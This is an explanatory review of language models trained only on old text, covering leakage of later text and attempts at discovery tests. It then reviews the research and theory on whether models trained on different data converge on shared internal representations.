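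Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases. Even so, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The version they released can also give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

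Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to probable sources. The model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library catalogues sometimes date every volume of a series by the year the series began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* started in 1789, so a volume that mentions the Civil Rights Act could pass a filter for text from before 1914.

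Searching for modern names and dates helps find later text, but it also produces false alarms. Kocur found that "Stalin" was a surname in the Polish press of 1914, and that a 1908 newspaper could mention 1968 because a loan would run until then. In one scanned encyclopedia, "1989" was a misreading of 1289. Catalogue dates failed to identify any of 13 scans from lending collections that hold modern editions. After all these checks, later text from just one of the two main sources still made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of Kocur's collection. Much of it was modern translations of older books. At 0.04%, a collection the size of talkie's would include about 100 million tokens of later text, or roughly a thousand books' worth.

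Recall tests can miss facts that leaked into the training data only once or twice. Luo and colleagues add that later social values may leak in too, and are harder to detect than facts. Leaks this small are unlikely to explain talkie's general test scores. They matter much more when someone claims that a model has predicted or discovered something from after its cutoff.

### Transcription and chat training

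Old documents have to be scanned and transcribed before a model can train on them. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on text from conventional transcription software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcripts of the same documents. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie's twin learned from text that was digital from the start, so part of its advantage over Talkie comes from cleaner text, not from the years the text covers.

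Modern AI transcribes old pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts, so they are developing their own transcription system for historical text.

Turning talkie into a chatbot introduced further modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then trained it to give answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred, which raised Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this stage, the smaller version of talkie wrote in the list format typical of websites. The last stage used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

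Luo and colleagues' results suggest that chat training taught talkie few facts from after its cutoff. If any correct extra detail counts as recall, even without the year, talkie's base model recalled 8.8% of events before the cutoff and its chat version 53.3%. For events after the cutoff, the figures were 0.3% and 0.9%. Chat training seems mostly to have taught talkie to express what it already knew, although Claude may also have supplied some facts from before 1931. The test doesn't show whether the training changed talkie's moral views.

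TypewriterLM's developers used a stricter method, limiting each answer in its chat training to words from an old source passage, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still wrote some of the questions and helped select the examples.

### Reaching later ideas

A model trained on text from before 1931 cannot work out who won the 1936 election, so failing to name the winner isn't evidence of poor reasoning. Examples in the prompt can, however, supply the rules of a programming language. Levine and colleagues showed models several Python functions, asked them to write new ones, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. Models trained on old text solved some problems and slowly improved with more training computation, but all their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples. In one case, the model had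 to reverse a cipher that shifted each letter forward by five places, and did so by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

Models of the same design trained on web text, which includes code, did far better, so size alone cannot explain the failures of the models trained on older text.

Discovering scientific laws is a harder test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. Talkie is unsuitable for this "Einstein test" because general relativity was well known by its 1930 cutoff. TypewriterLM's cutoff is early enough, but Luo and colleagues stress that the test needs training data free of text from after the cutoff.

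In *Machina Mirabilis*, Michael Hla tried something similar with GPT-1900. Hla trained the model further on physics texts, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train it to work out why 19th-century physics could not explain certain observations. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a physics score of 0.58 for this version and lists a later version as the best.

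Even a high score would be weak evidence of discovery, because someone who knew the later physics had chosen the observations and presented them as a problem for the old theory. The original physicists had to notice much of this for themselves. Later knowledge may also have leaked into the training. Another card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, states that the standard base model includes some data from after 1900, and the version that scored 0.58 appears to descend from that model. Hla also made a line of models from pre-1900 text only. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900's chat training also used answers written by modern models.

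*GPT-1905*, a model of the same size with a cutoff five years later, has information about Max Planck's early work on quantum theory but not about special relativity. It also trained on nearly twice as much text, so comparing the two models on the same physics problems would not isolate the effect of the later cutoff.

A low score would be weak evidence that the records of 1900 were insufficient for deriving relativity or quantum theory. GPT-1900's base model got 23.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, which is about what guessing would give. A model this weak would probably fail to derive either theory from any records. Einstein's success also shows that the evidence available by 1915 was enough for at least one person. A larger model could still fail because of its data if its training text left out what Einstein had used. Much of the physics of the time appeared in German,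 while these models learned mainly from English, and transcription software probably garbled many of the equations.

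## Do models trained on different data represent things alike?

Talkie and its modern twin often give different answers, but answers show only part of what two models have in common. Two models could disagree about the morality of smacking children and still organise animals, vehicles and cities in much the same way internally. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are becoming more alike internally, with networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The shadows correspond to the training data, and larger models with more varied data should recover more of the reality that produced it.

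If the hypothesis is right, the choice of data matters less as models improve, because text, images and sound all lead to the same representation.

### Counting shared neighbours

The numbers in one model's representations have no fixed relation to the numbers in another's, and the lists may differ in length. Researchers therefore compare which items each model represents as similar. Huh and colleagues used neighbour overlap, also known as mutual k-nearest neighbours. For each item i, let A(i) be the k other items whose representations are closest to it in one model, and B(i) the k closest in the other. For n items,

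neighbour overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

which is the average share of nearest neighbours that the two models have in common.

Suppose an image model receives photographs of five things and a language model receives their captions. With k = 2, the nearest neighbours might be these, closest first:

| Item | Image model | Language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
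| Wolf | dog, cat | tiger, cat | 1 |
| Cat | tiger, dog | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Tiger | cat, dog | wolf, cat | 1 |
| Car | tiger, cat | dog, cat | 1 |

The models share 6 of 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.6. With only the nearest neighbour counted (k = 1), it would be zero, because the image model puts the dog closest to the wolf, which looks similar, while the language model puts it closest to the cat, which is also a pet.

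Even 0.6 is only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. Each item has only four possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would share half of their nearest neighbours on average. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of nearest neighbours compared and n is the number of items.

### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They counted how many of 19 image classification tasks each model could solve, and measured how much the models agreed on each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours in a set of 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved many tasks were more similar to each other than models that solved few. However, most of the 78 were small networks, each trained on a different set of images, many of them artificial. The weak models may therefore have differed from each other partly because their training data differed.

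The researchers also compared vision models with language models, and the result was more surprising. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models, then compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

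The highest score was about 0.16, meaning the models shared 1.6 of 10 neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise, or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

The training data affected the scores. CLIP, a vision model trained on images and their captions, matched the language models better than other vision models did, but the match weakened after further training on image classification alone. More detailed captions also raised the scores. Huh and colleagues accept that two models cannot converge fully if their data contains different information. For example, a photograph can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no caption conveys everything about watching a solar eclipse.

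They also returned to colour, which text-only models arrange much as people perceive it. They counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, then converted the counts to pointwise mutual information. Colours arranged by this measure formed roughly the same pattern as in the language models. The photographs and text therefore contained similar information about this one small domain.

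### Chance similarity in large models

Other measures compare the similarities between all pairs of items, not just the nearest neighbours. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' tables of these similarities and gives a score of 1 if the tables have the same pattern.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that such scores rise with the size of the models even when the representations are unrelated. Suppose each of n items gets two unrelated lists of d random numbers. If the lists are long, each item is similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to everything else in both sets of lists, so the two tables of similarities look alike. The average CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.16 for lists of 192 numbers and 0.89 for lists of 8,192. The models in the original comparison had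 lists in about this range of lengths.

Deep models also have an advantage because the search for the best-matching layers covers more pairs. Two models with 12 and 32 layers have 384 possible pairs, while two with 24 and 80 layers have 1,920. The highest of 1,920 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 384.

Gröger and colleagues estimate the effect of chance by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions to the images, which destroys any real relationship, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the score c that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. If the real score is s, the corrected score is

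(s − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if s is below c. A score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, while a perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

They applied this chance correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Other measures that use all the items also lost most of their trend. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The chance level of neighbour overlap depends on k and the number of items, not on the length of the representations, so there was little to correct.

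Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between those nearby items. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and describe it as a refinement of the original, since two models with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours. Their results show that most of the evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement came from chance, though they do not prove that no such convergence is happening.

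### Fifteen million images

With only 1,024 images, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour in both models may be the only other car. In a large one, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make of car in the language model, so the two no longer match, though both are reasonable.

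The researchers kept the original 1,024 images as test items and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. They used DINOv2, a vision model that learned without captions, and OpenLLaMA, an open language model.

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so some agreement remains. But fewer than one neighbour in a hundred is shared, and many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. Two vision models or two language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections, so the greater difficulty of the test can't be the only cause of the fall.

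When k, the number of neighbours compared for each item, was always 1% of the collection, the overlap between the vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. In a collection of 15 million items, 1% is 150,000 neighbours. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models agree about broad categories. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%, so they consider the agreement that Gröger and colleagues called local to be coarse too. The tendency of better language models to match vision models more closely also disappeared in a collection of a million items when k was 10, but returned when k was 1% of the collection.

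A short caption given to a language model could describe any of a thousand similar photographs. To find out how much this matters, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for images in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Longer captions made the vision and language models' representations more alike, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

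They then compared how the models ranked the distances between pairs of images. Across all the images, vision and language models agreed 51–58% as much as vision models agreed with each other. Within single categories, they agreed 77–85% as much. Koepke and colleagues describe the disagreement as mainly about fine detail, but the lower agreement across all the images suggests that the models also disagree about the distances between images in different categories.

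A vision model and a language model might also differ because even a 500-word caption leaves out much of what a photograph shows, and the choice of details depended on Gemini. The experiment shows that longer captions of this kind are not enough, but it didn't test text containing all the information in the image.

### Links and distances

The local measures in Gröger and colleagues' study mostly compared which items were close together, while the global ones compared actual distances or similarities, so the two groups differed in both scale and the use of distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences. For a global measure that doesn't compare distances, it counts how many links two models' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the items.

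On the same 204 pairs of models, the shared links remained after correcting for chance and generally increased with the models' ability, as neighbour overlap did. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are linked at the global scale too.

However, the tree is less global than it sounds. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and a link can be the nearest-neighbour link for at most two items, so more than half of the tree's links join an item to its nearest neighbour. This may partly explain why the tree measure correlated at 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

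To bring in distances, the researchers gave each shared link a weight that depended on how closely the models agreed about its length. If the length is a in one model and b in the other, after adjusting for overall scale, the weight is

exp(−|ln(a/b)| / τ),

where a smaller τ is stricter. The last two columns show how much of the corrected agreement remained, compared with counting links alone:

| τ | Weight of a link 10% longer in one model | Neighbours | Spanning tree |
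|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this fall is inevitable, because a stricter rule can only lower the weights. The relationship with model ability also weakened as the rule became stricter, which is more informative. Better models were more likely to link the same items, but this trend was much weaker for the exact distances. These results all come from the original 1,024 images, so they do not answer the objection that the agreement is coarse.

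### What remains in dispute

These research groups agree on more than their titles suggest. They all find that vision and language models agree more than chance would predict. They also accept that, among the models in the original study, better language models agreed more with vision models on the 1,024 images. Koepke and colleagues grant that the models share broad categories, but they think convergence on a single representation would also require agreement on fine detail. Gröger and colleagues accept that the models converge on which items are neighbours, and You and colleagues think this extends to the links that connect the whole collection. None of the later studies found strong evidence that vision and language models are converging on the same distances between items.

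The main open question is whether detailed agreement will appear as models improve. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models with the vision model DINOv2 on the original images. The earlier trend had predicted that models better at reasoning and knowledge tests would match DINOv2 more closely, but recent ones did not. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or everyday common sense. However, they compared the new language models with existing vision models, and even the largest of these may limit the agreement. They left for later work whether improving both kinds of model together would increase agreement.

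The cause of the remaining gap is also uncertain. It could be what captions omit, differences between the training datasets, or how each kind of network learns. Studies that control the training data help separate these explanations.

### Varying the training data

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks on datasets that shared anything from none to all of their examples. The networks in each pair had the same design and the same amount of training data. Some pairs classified images, some compressed and reconstructed images, and others were language models. In most cases, the more training examples two networks shared, the more similar their representations were. This also held for test data unlike anything in training.

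They measured similarity with CKA and did not correct it for chance. But chance is unlikely to have produced the trend, because models of the same design have representations of the same length, so it should have raised the scores by a similar amount at every level of overlap.

The researchers then kept the images the same and changed the labels. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit. In one pair, the first model learned to name the shape and the second to name the digit. In other pairs, each model learned two tasks and shared one of them with the other model. For example, one model named shape and digit while the other named shape and colour. In the last pair, both models named all three features. Models that shared more tasks had more similar representations, which suggests that the labels in the training data matter as well as the images.

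The largest language models train on overlapping collections of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles, so some of their similarity may come from shared documents rather than from separate records of the same world. The experiment used small models, so it doesn't show how much of the similarity between large ones comes from shared documents. It also didn't include models with different designs.

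The amount of data seems to matter too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared how English words are arranged in language models and in text-embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single representation. Neighbour overlap was higher for common words than for rare ones. The shortfall in overlap was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common had about half the shortfall. The error of an average shrinks in the same way as the sample gets larger. The pattern remained when the comparison was limited to words of one grammatical type, or to words that every model treated as a single token.

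In a wider comparison of text and image models, agreement between two models tended to rise with the size of the smaller of their two training sets. This is a correlation, and models with more data also tend to be newer. But it fits the finding that models learn frequent facts more reliably. Two models may represent a rare word differently because it appears too rarely in both training sets.

Bangachev and colleagues also suggest why models could agree on neighbours but not on distances. Suppose every model represents a tiger as a combination of attributes such as "cat-like", "striped" and "dangerous". Models that identify the same attributes will tend to find the same neighbours, because neighbours share many attributes. But if one model gives more weight to stripes and another to danger, their distances will differ. Consistent with this, when the researchers extracted such attributes from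 the representations and compared those instead, the overlap usually rose, especially between image and text models.

A shared environment can have a similar effect to shared data. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that learned to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope on it. Each network received its images through a different vision model. The networks whose vision models were transformers generally became more alike during training, but the one with a convolutional vision model, which has a different design, did not clearly become more like the others.

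### Molecules, materials and proteins

Scientific data allows a stricter test than captions, because different records of a molecule can contain nearly the same information. A chemist can write a molecule as a string of letters that records which atoms are bonded, or as a list of the atoms' positions in space. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins trained on such records, along with a few general language models.

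For small molecules, models that take strings as input and models that take atomic positions had clearly similar representations. They scored higher than any pair of language and vision models that Huh and colleagues had tested on the same measure, a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours. The molecules in this test were close to their most stable shapes, so the bonds largely determined the positions, and the two kinds of input contained much the same information. Protein models based on sequences and those based on structures were nearly twice as similar as the best such pairs for small molecules.

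Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of the most accurate one. But the effect of the training data depended on what the researchers tested.

On materials like those in the training data, the weaker models each had a different, incomplete representation. Models of different designs trained on the same dataset were more alike than models of the same design trained on different datasets. For example, a model called eSEN was more similar to a model of another design trained on the same materials than to another eSEN trained on other materials.

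The pattern reversed on molecules much larger and more complex than those most of the models had trained on. The representations of nearly all the models carried almost the same information, and models of the same design resembled each other most. But their predictions were poor, and their representations were similar because they all lacked information needed to describe these molecules. A high similarity score can therefore mean either that models have learned the same information or that they all lack the information they need.

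Comparing how similar models' representations are with how accurate the models are helps to tell these cases apart. One set of models predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented the molecules differently from the other accurate models. On a more varied set of molecules, these models did much worse than Orb V3, the family that includes the most accurate model on the small molecules. This suggests that what they had learned may not carry over well to other kinds of molecule.

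### Galaxies

Astronomers can measure some properties of a galaxy independently of any model. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues used such measurements to test whether models that agree more also represent the physical world better. They studied eleven families of models, including general-purpose vision models not further trained on astronomy. The data included images from several telescopes and spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength.

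The researchers used probes to read three properties of each galaxy from the models' representations: its redshift (which indicates its distance), the total mass of its stars, and its rate of star formation relative to its mass. Larger models did better. Neighbour overlap between models rose with their performance on these properties, but CKA did not. This was true even between models given images and models given spectra. The two kinds of data look nothing alike, so superficial features of the input could hardly explain the agreement.

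The result supports the narrower hypothesis about neighbours. It also connects agreement between models to measured facts about the world, which a comparison of images with captions does not do. But it covers a few properties that astronomers already knew were important and could read from both kinds of data. Models might agree less about features that only one of the instruments records.

### Untrained models that look alike

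Some similarity between models exists before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models of the same designs, with random parameters. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared design, and that training makes them less alike.

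They did not correct these scores by shuffling, and chance could have raised them a lot. These models' representations are roughly 1,500 to 5,000 numbers long. With 800 items, unrelated lists of random numbers of those lengths would have an average CKA of about 0.66 to 0.86. The score of 0.864 is therefore weak evidence that the untrained models had anything in common. Trained models can score lower because their representations tend to vary mostly in a few directions, so they behave like shorter lists and chance raises their scores less.

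But chance can't explain the whole result. Usama and Chang also measured neighbour overlap with k = 5, for which the chance level is only 0.006. The overlap was 0.592 for the untrained models and 0.435 for the trained ones, so the untrained models were more alike in which problems they represented as similar.

A likely reason is that a random network still gives similar representations to similar inputs. Two problems that share many words tend to have similar representations in any untrained language model. Training then makes each model's representations depend on other features of the text. On this account, the similarity between untrained models reflects the wording of the problems rather than the world they describe.

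This is a serious problem when comparing two language models, but it matters less when comparing images with captions, because pixels and text share no wording. To show that training made two language models converge, researchers need to compare the result with untrained models as well as with shuffled data.

Usama and Chang also asked whether similar representations go with similar reasoning. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. This suggests that the models process a question in similar ways but differ more as they prepare an answer. Chance could contribute to the early score, but it seems unlikely to produce so large a gap between layers of the same length.

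The models were also more similar on the problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). Each group contained about 200 problems, so chance should have affected them about equally. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the problems most got wrong. As with the unfamiliar molecules, greater similarity went with worse performance, but in mathematics it went with better performance. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do a calculation, so models that succeed must work in similar ways.

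The evidence about reasoning is indirect, since none of these tests compared the steps the models took to reach their answers. In another test, a probe trained on one model was used to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. Its predictions were right 66% of the time, against 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probe used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. Two models can therefore represent the same information without relying on it much.

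### Translating between models without examples

If two models arrange the same things in the same pattern, we should be able to match their representations without knowing in advance which ones correspond. Similarly, a reader can line up two unlabelled maps of the same towns, even with one of them rotated, if the distances between towns are irregular enough.

As Edamadaka and colleagues describe it, Jha and colleagues in 2025 translated text representations directly between language models of very different designs, sizes and training data, without any paired examples. The method uses cycle consistency, the requirement that a representation translated from one model to another and back should end up where it started. Many wrong translations also meet this requirement, so the translated representations must also fit the pattern of the second model's own.

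Successful unpaired translation is some of the best evidence for convergence between text models. To measure neighbour overlap, a researcher has to specify which items correspond, whereas unpaired translation infers this from the shape of the data. If two models had organised language in unrelated ways, it would be hard to explain why a translation between them works for new texts.

Translation between text models fits the high overlap that Koepke and colleagues found between pairs of language models, even among millions of items, but it does not show that text and images share the same shape. Koepke and colleagues cite the translation work among several studies that people often take as evidence for convergence, and object that the studies' settings are restricted. Another of these studies matched images to words without paired examples, but its collections had only about a hundred categories.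 Success there requires agreement only about broad categories, which nobody in the dispute denies.

Even when one model's representations can be translated into another's, the two models may have learned their common pattern from similar training texts rather than from the world. Text models often train on many of the same web pages, and even when the pages differ, their writers share languages and subjects and tend to leave out the same things. A stronger test would use models trained on texts from different periods or languages, with no documents in common, and measure how much worse the translation between them became.

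## What a shared world guarantees in theory

Two models that learn from the same world are guaranteed to form the same picture of it, given enough data, only if three premises hold. Their training data must carry the same information, that data must determine what a learner predicts, and learners that make the same predictions must represent things in the same way. Even then, the shared representation might reflect something other than the world, such as the models' common design. Some of these premises have been proved, but only under conditions that real training often doesn't meet.

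### Two learners and one coin

Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, and several learners estimate this share from records of its flips. Each is a Bayesian, which means that it starts with a probability for every possible value (its prior) and updates these by the rules of probability. With a prior called Beta(a, b), the estimate after h heads and t tails is

(a + h) / (a + b + h + t),

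as if the learner had already seen a heads and b tails. A learner with the prior Beta(1,1) treats all values as equally likely, while one with Beta(10,1) strongly expects heads. A third learner starts with Beta(1,1) but gets a record that silently leaves out half of the tails. If exactly 60% of the flips are heads, their estimates are:

| Flips | Full record, Beta(1,1) | Full record, Beta(10,1) | Half the tails missing, Beta(1,1) |
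|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.762 | 0.700 |
| 100 | 0.598 | 0.631 | 0.744 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.749 |
| 100,000 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.750 |

The first two learners started with very different priors, but after 1,000 flips those priors hardly matter. The third learner started with the same prior as the first but settles on 0.75, and more data only makes it more confident. Its estimate matches its record, in which three out of four entries are heads. If it knew about the omission, it could count every tail twice and get the right answer.

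### When opinions merge

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about learners who see the same data. Let P and Q be two learners' probabilities for everything that could appear in an endless record. After both have seen the first n entries, their largest disagreement about any future event E is

dₙ = max |P(E | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(E | x₁, …, xₙ)|.

If Q gives zero probability to every event to which P gives zero probability, then dₙ shrinks to zero as the record grows, with probability 1 according to Q. For both learners to expect this, they must give zero probability to the same events. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, show that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. The theorem also assumes that probabilities add up in the usual way over infinite lists of events. Without this assumption,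 learners can satisfy standard axioms of rational choice, start with compatible opinions and still disagree forever.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives a simple case in which learners never agree. If one is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it does so 75% of the time, no data will change either one's mind. The lecture also explains that, strictly, the theorem does not cover a coin with a fixed bias of 60%, because a prior spread over all values gives any exact value a probability of zero, which breaks the theorem's condition. Agreement in that case follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which large amounts of data make the learners' remaining uncertainty almost the same whatever their priors.

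Merging can be slow. QuantEcon simulated two learners watching a coin that landed heads 65% of the time. One began by expecting 11% heads and the other 89%. After 600 flips, their predictions for the next flip differed by about 1 percentage point, but their probabilities for some event involving the infinite sequence of future flips still differed by 23 points.

The missing tails break the more basic condition that both learners see the same record. Two learners who both get the filtered record will merge at 0.75, so their complete agreement doesn't show that they are right about the coin. Models trained on the same web pages are in a similar position wherever people leave out the same things.

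### What a record never shows

Now suppose a camera records the shape and colour of many objects, and a robot hand records their shape and weight. With unlimited data, a system trained on the camera's record learns how often each shape occurs with each colour, and one trained on the hand's record learns how often each shape occurs with each weight. The two systems must agree about how common each shape is, but they need not agree about colour or weight.

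Combining what two models have learned would not fill every gap. If one has learned that half of the balls are red and the other that half are heavy, the share that are both could be anything from zero to 50%. Only data that record both color and weight for the same balls can settle it. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two models' inputs share, and the capacity of each model, limit how closely their representations can match.

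Sharing a feature may not be enough if a learner cannot recognise it in an unfamiliar form. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. Huh and colleagues expect that such a person could not do so at once but could match sight to touch after some visual experience. They cite evidence that blind children given sight learn this quickly.

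Identical information can even push learners apart. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, studies which public signals can do this on several issues at once, and finds that evidence of how issues go together is one of them. Suppose that two learners consider claims A and B to be unrelated. Both then find out that the claims are either both true or both false:

| | Learner 1, before | Learner 1, after | Learner 2, before | Learner 2, after |
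|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Probability of B | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Both learners followed the rules of probability, yet they now disagree more about each claim than they did before. If the record only ever reveals whether the two claims match, that disagreement will remain. This is consistent with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because merging concerns predictions of what the record will contain. The learners never disagreed about those, since both had given a match a probability of 56%. They disagree about whether each claim is true, which the record doesn't show.

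### From co-occurrence to a common representation

Learners that disagree about probabilities can still organise things in similar ways. Suppose the learners observe many different coins, and one learner again misses half of the tails. If a coin lands heads with probability p, that learner will estimate the probability as 2p/(1 + p), so coins at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 appear at 0.33, 0.75 and 0.95. Every estimate is wrong and the distances between coins have changed, but the order is the same and coins that are close together mostly stay close together. Two models can therefore have a high neighbour overlap even when one of them is systematically wrong.

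Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why models trained on different kinds of records might end up with the same representation. They imagine a world made up of a sequence of separate events, each of which produces a record such as a picture or a sentence. A contrastive learner has to distinguish "positive" pairs of records, which come from nearby times, from "negative" pairs, which come from random times. It gives each record x a list of numbers, f(x), and judges a pair a and b by the product f(a)·f(b) (multiply the matching numbers and add the results).

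The best possible judgement is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is positive. By Bayes' rule, this is

ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two records turn up close together. The first term is their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure of co-occurrence that also explains the circle of months. With enough data and successful training, and if the pattern of co-occurrence is smooth enough for lists of numbers to reproduce it,

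f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c.

So far, this concerns only the records. The next step assumes that every event produces exactly one record and that every record could have come from only one event. Two records then occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, so they have the same PMI. If x₁ and x₂ are pictures of the events z₁ and z₂, and y₁ and y₂ are sentences about them, then

f(x₁)·f(x₂) − c = PMI(z₁, z₂) = g(y₁)·g(y₂) − c′,

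where g is the text learner's representation and c′ its constant. The two learners have never seen each other's data, but their tables of products match except for a constant.

Captions break the one-to-one assumption when they use one word for different things or describe the same scene in different ways. Suppose huskies and poodles are equally common, but huskies appear near snow three times as often as chance would predict and poodles only a fifth as often. An image learner finds PMI values with snow of ln 3 (1.10) for huskies and ln 0.2 (−1.61) for poodles. If the captions use "dog" for both, the text learner finds a single value of ln 1.6 (0.47). The two learners disagree even though each has correctly recovered the relations in its own record.

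Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only for lossless records, and they present this table of PMI values as one candidate for what models converge on. Bangachev and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on what the common representation is.

### A theorem and a reply

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, went further and proved a convergence theorem for a different type of learner. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns to give similar representations to two views of the same thing, with an extra rule to stop it from giving everything the same representation. The theorem covers JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data. They learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, under these conditions:

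- every record fully identifies the state of the world behind it;
- the training pairs link the same states, equally often, in each kind of data;
- training reaches the best possible solution, and rotating that solution is the only way to get another equally good one.

When the pairs differ between the two kinds of data, a second theorem limits how far apart the representations can be.

The theory suggests training on pairs of texts that describe the same scene, instead of on a text and its continuation. In the experiments, a text model trained on such pairs needed far less data to match an image model's neighbours. A JEPA trained on 21.6 million samples matched the image model about as well as a next-token predictor trained on 900 million samples from the same collection.

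Within weeks, Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, pointed out a problem with the third condition. If the two views in every pair show exactly the same state, training rewards a network for treating them alike but gives it no information about how one state relates to another. For example, suppose the world contains a cat, a dog and a car, all equally common, and each network represents a thing by a single number:

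| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

Each network gives all views of the cat the same number, and both satisfy the extra rule that the numbers must average zero with a variance of 1, so both are perfect solutions. But the first puts the cat and the dog at opposite ends with the car between them, while the second puts the cat and the dog together. The two sets of numbers are uncorrelated, and no rotation can make them match (for a single number, rotation just means switching the sign).

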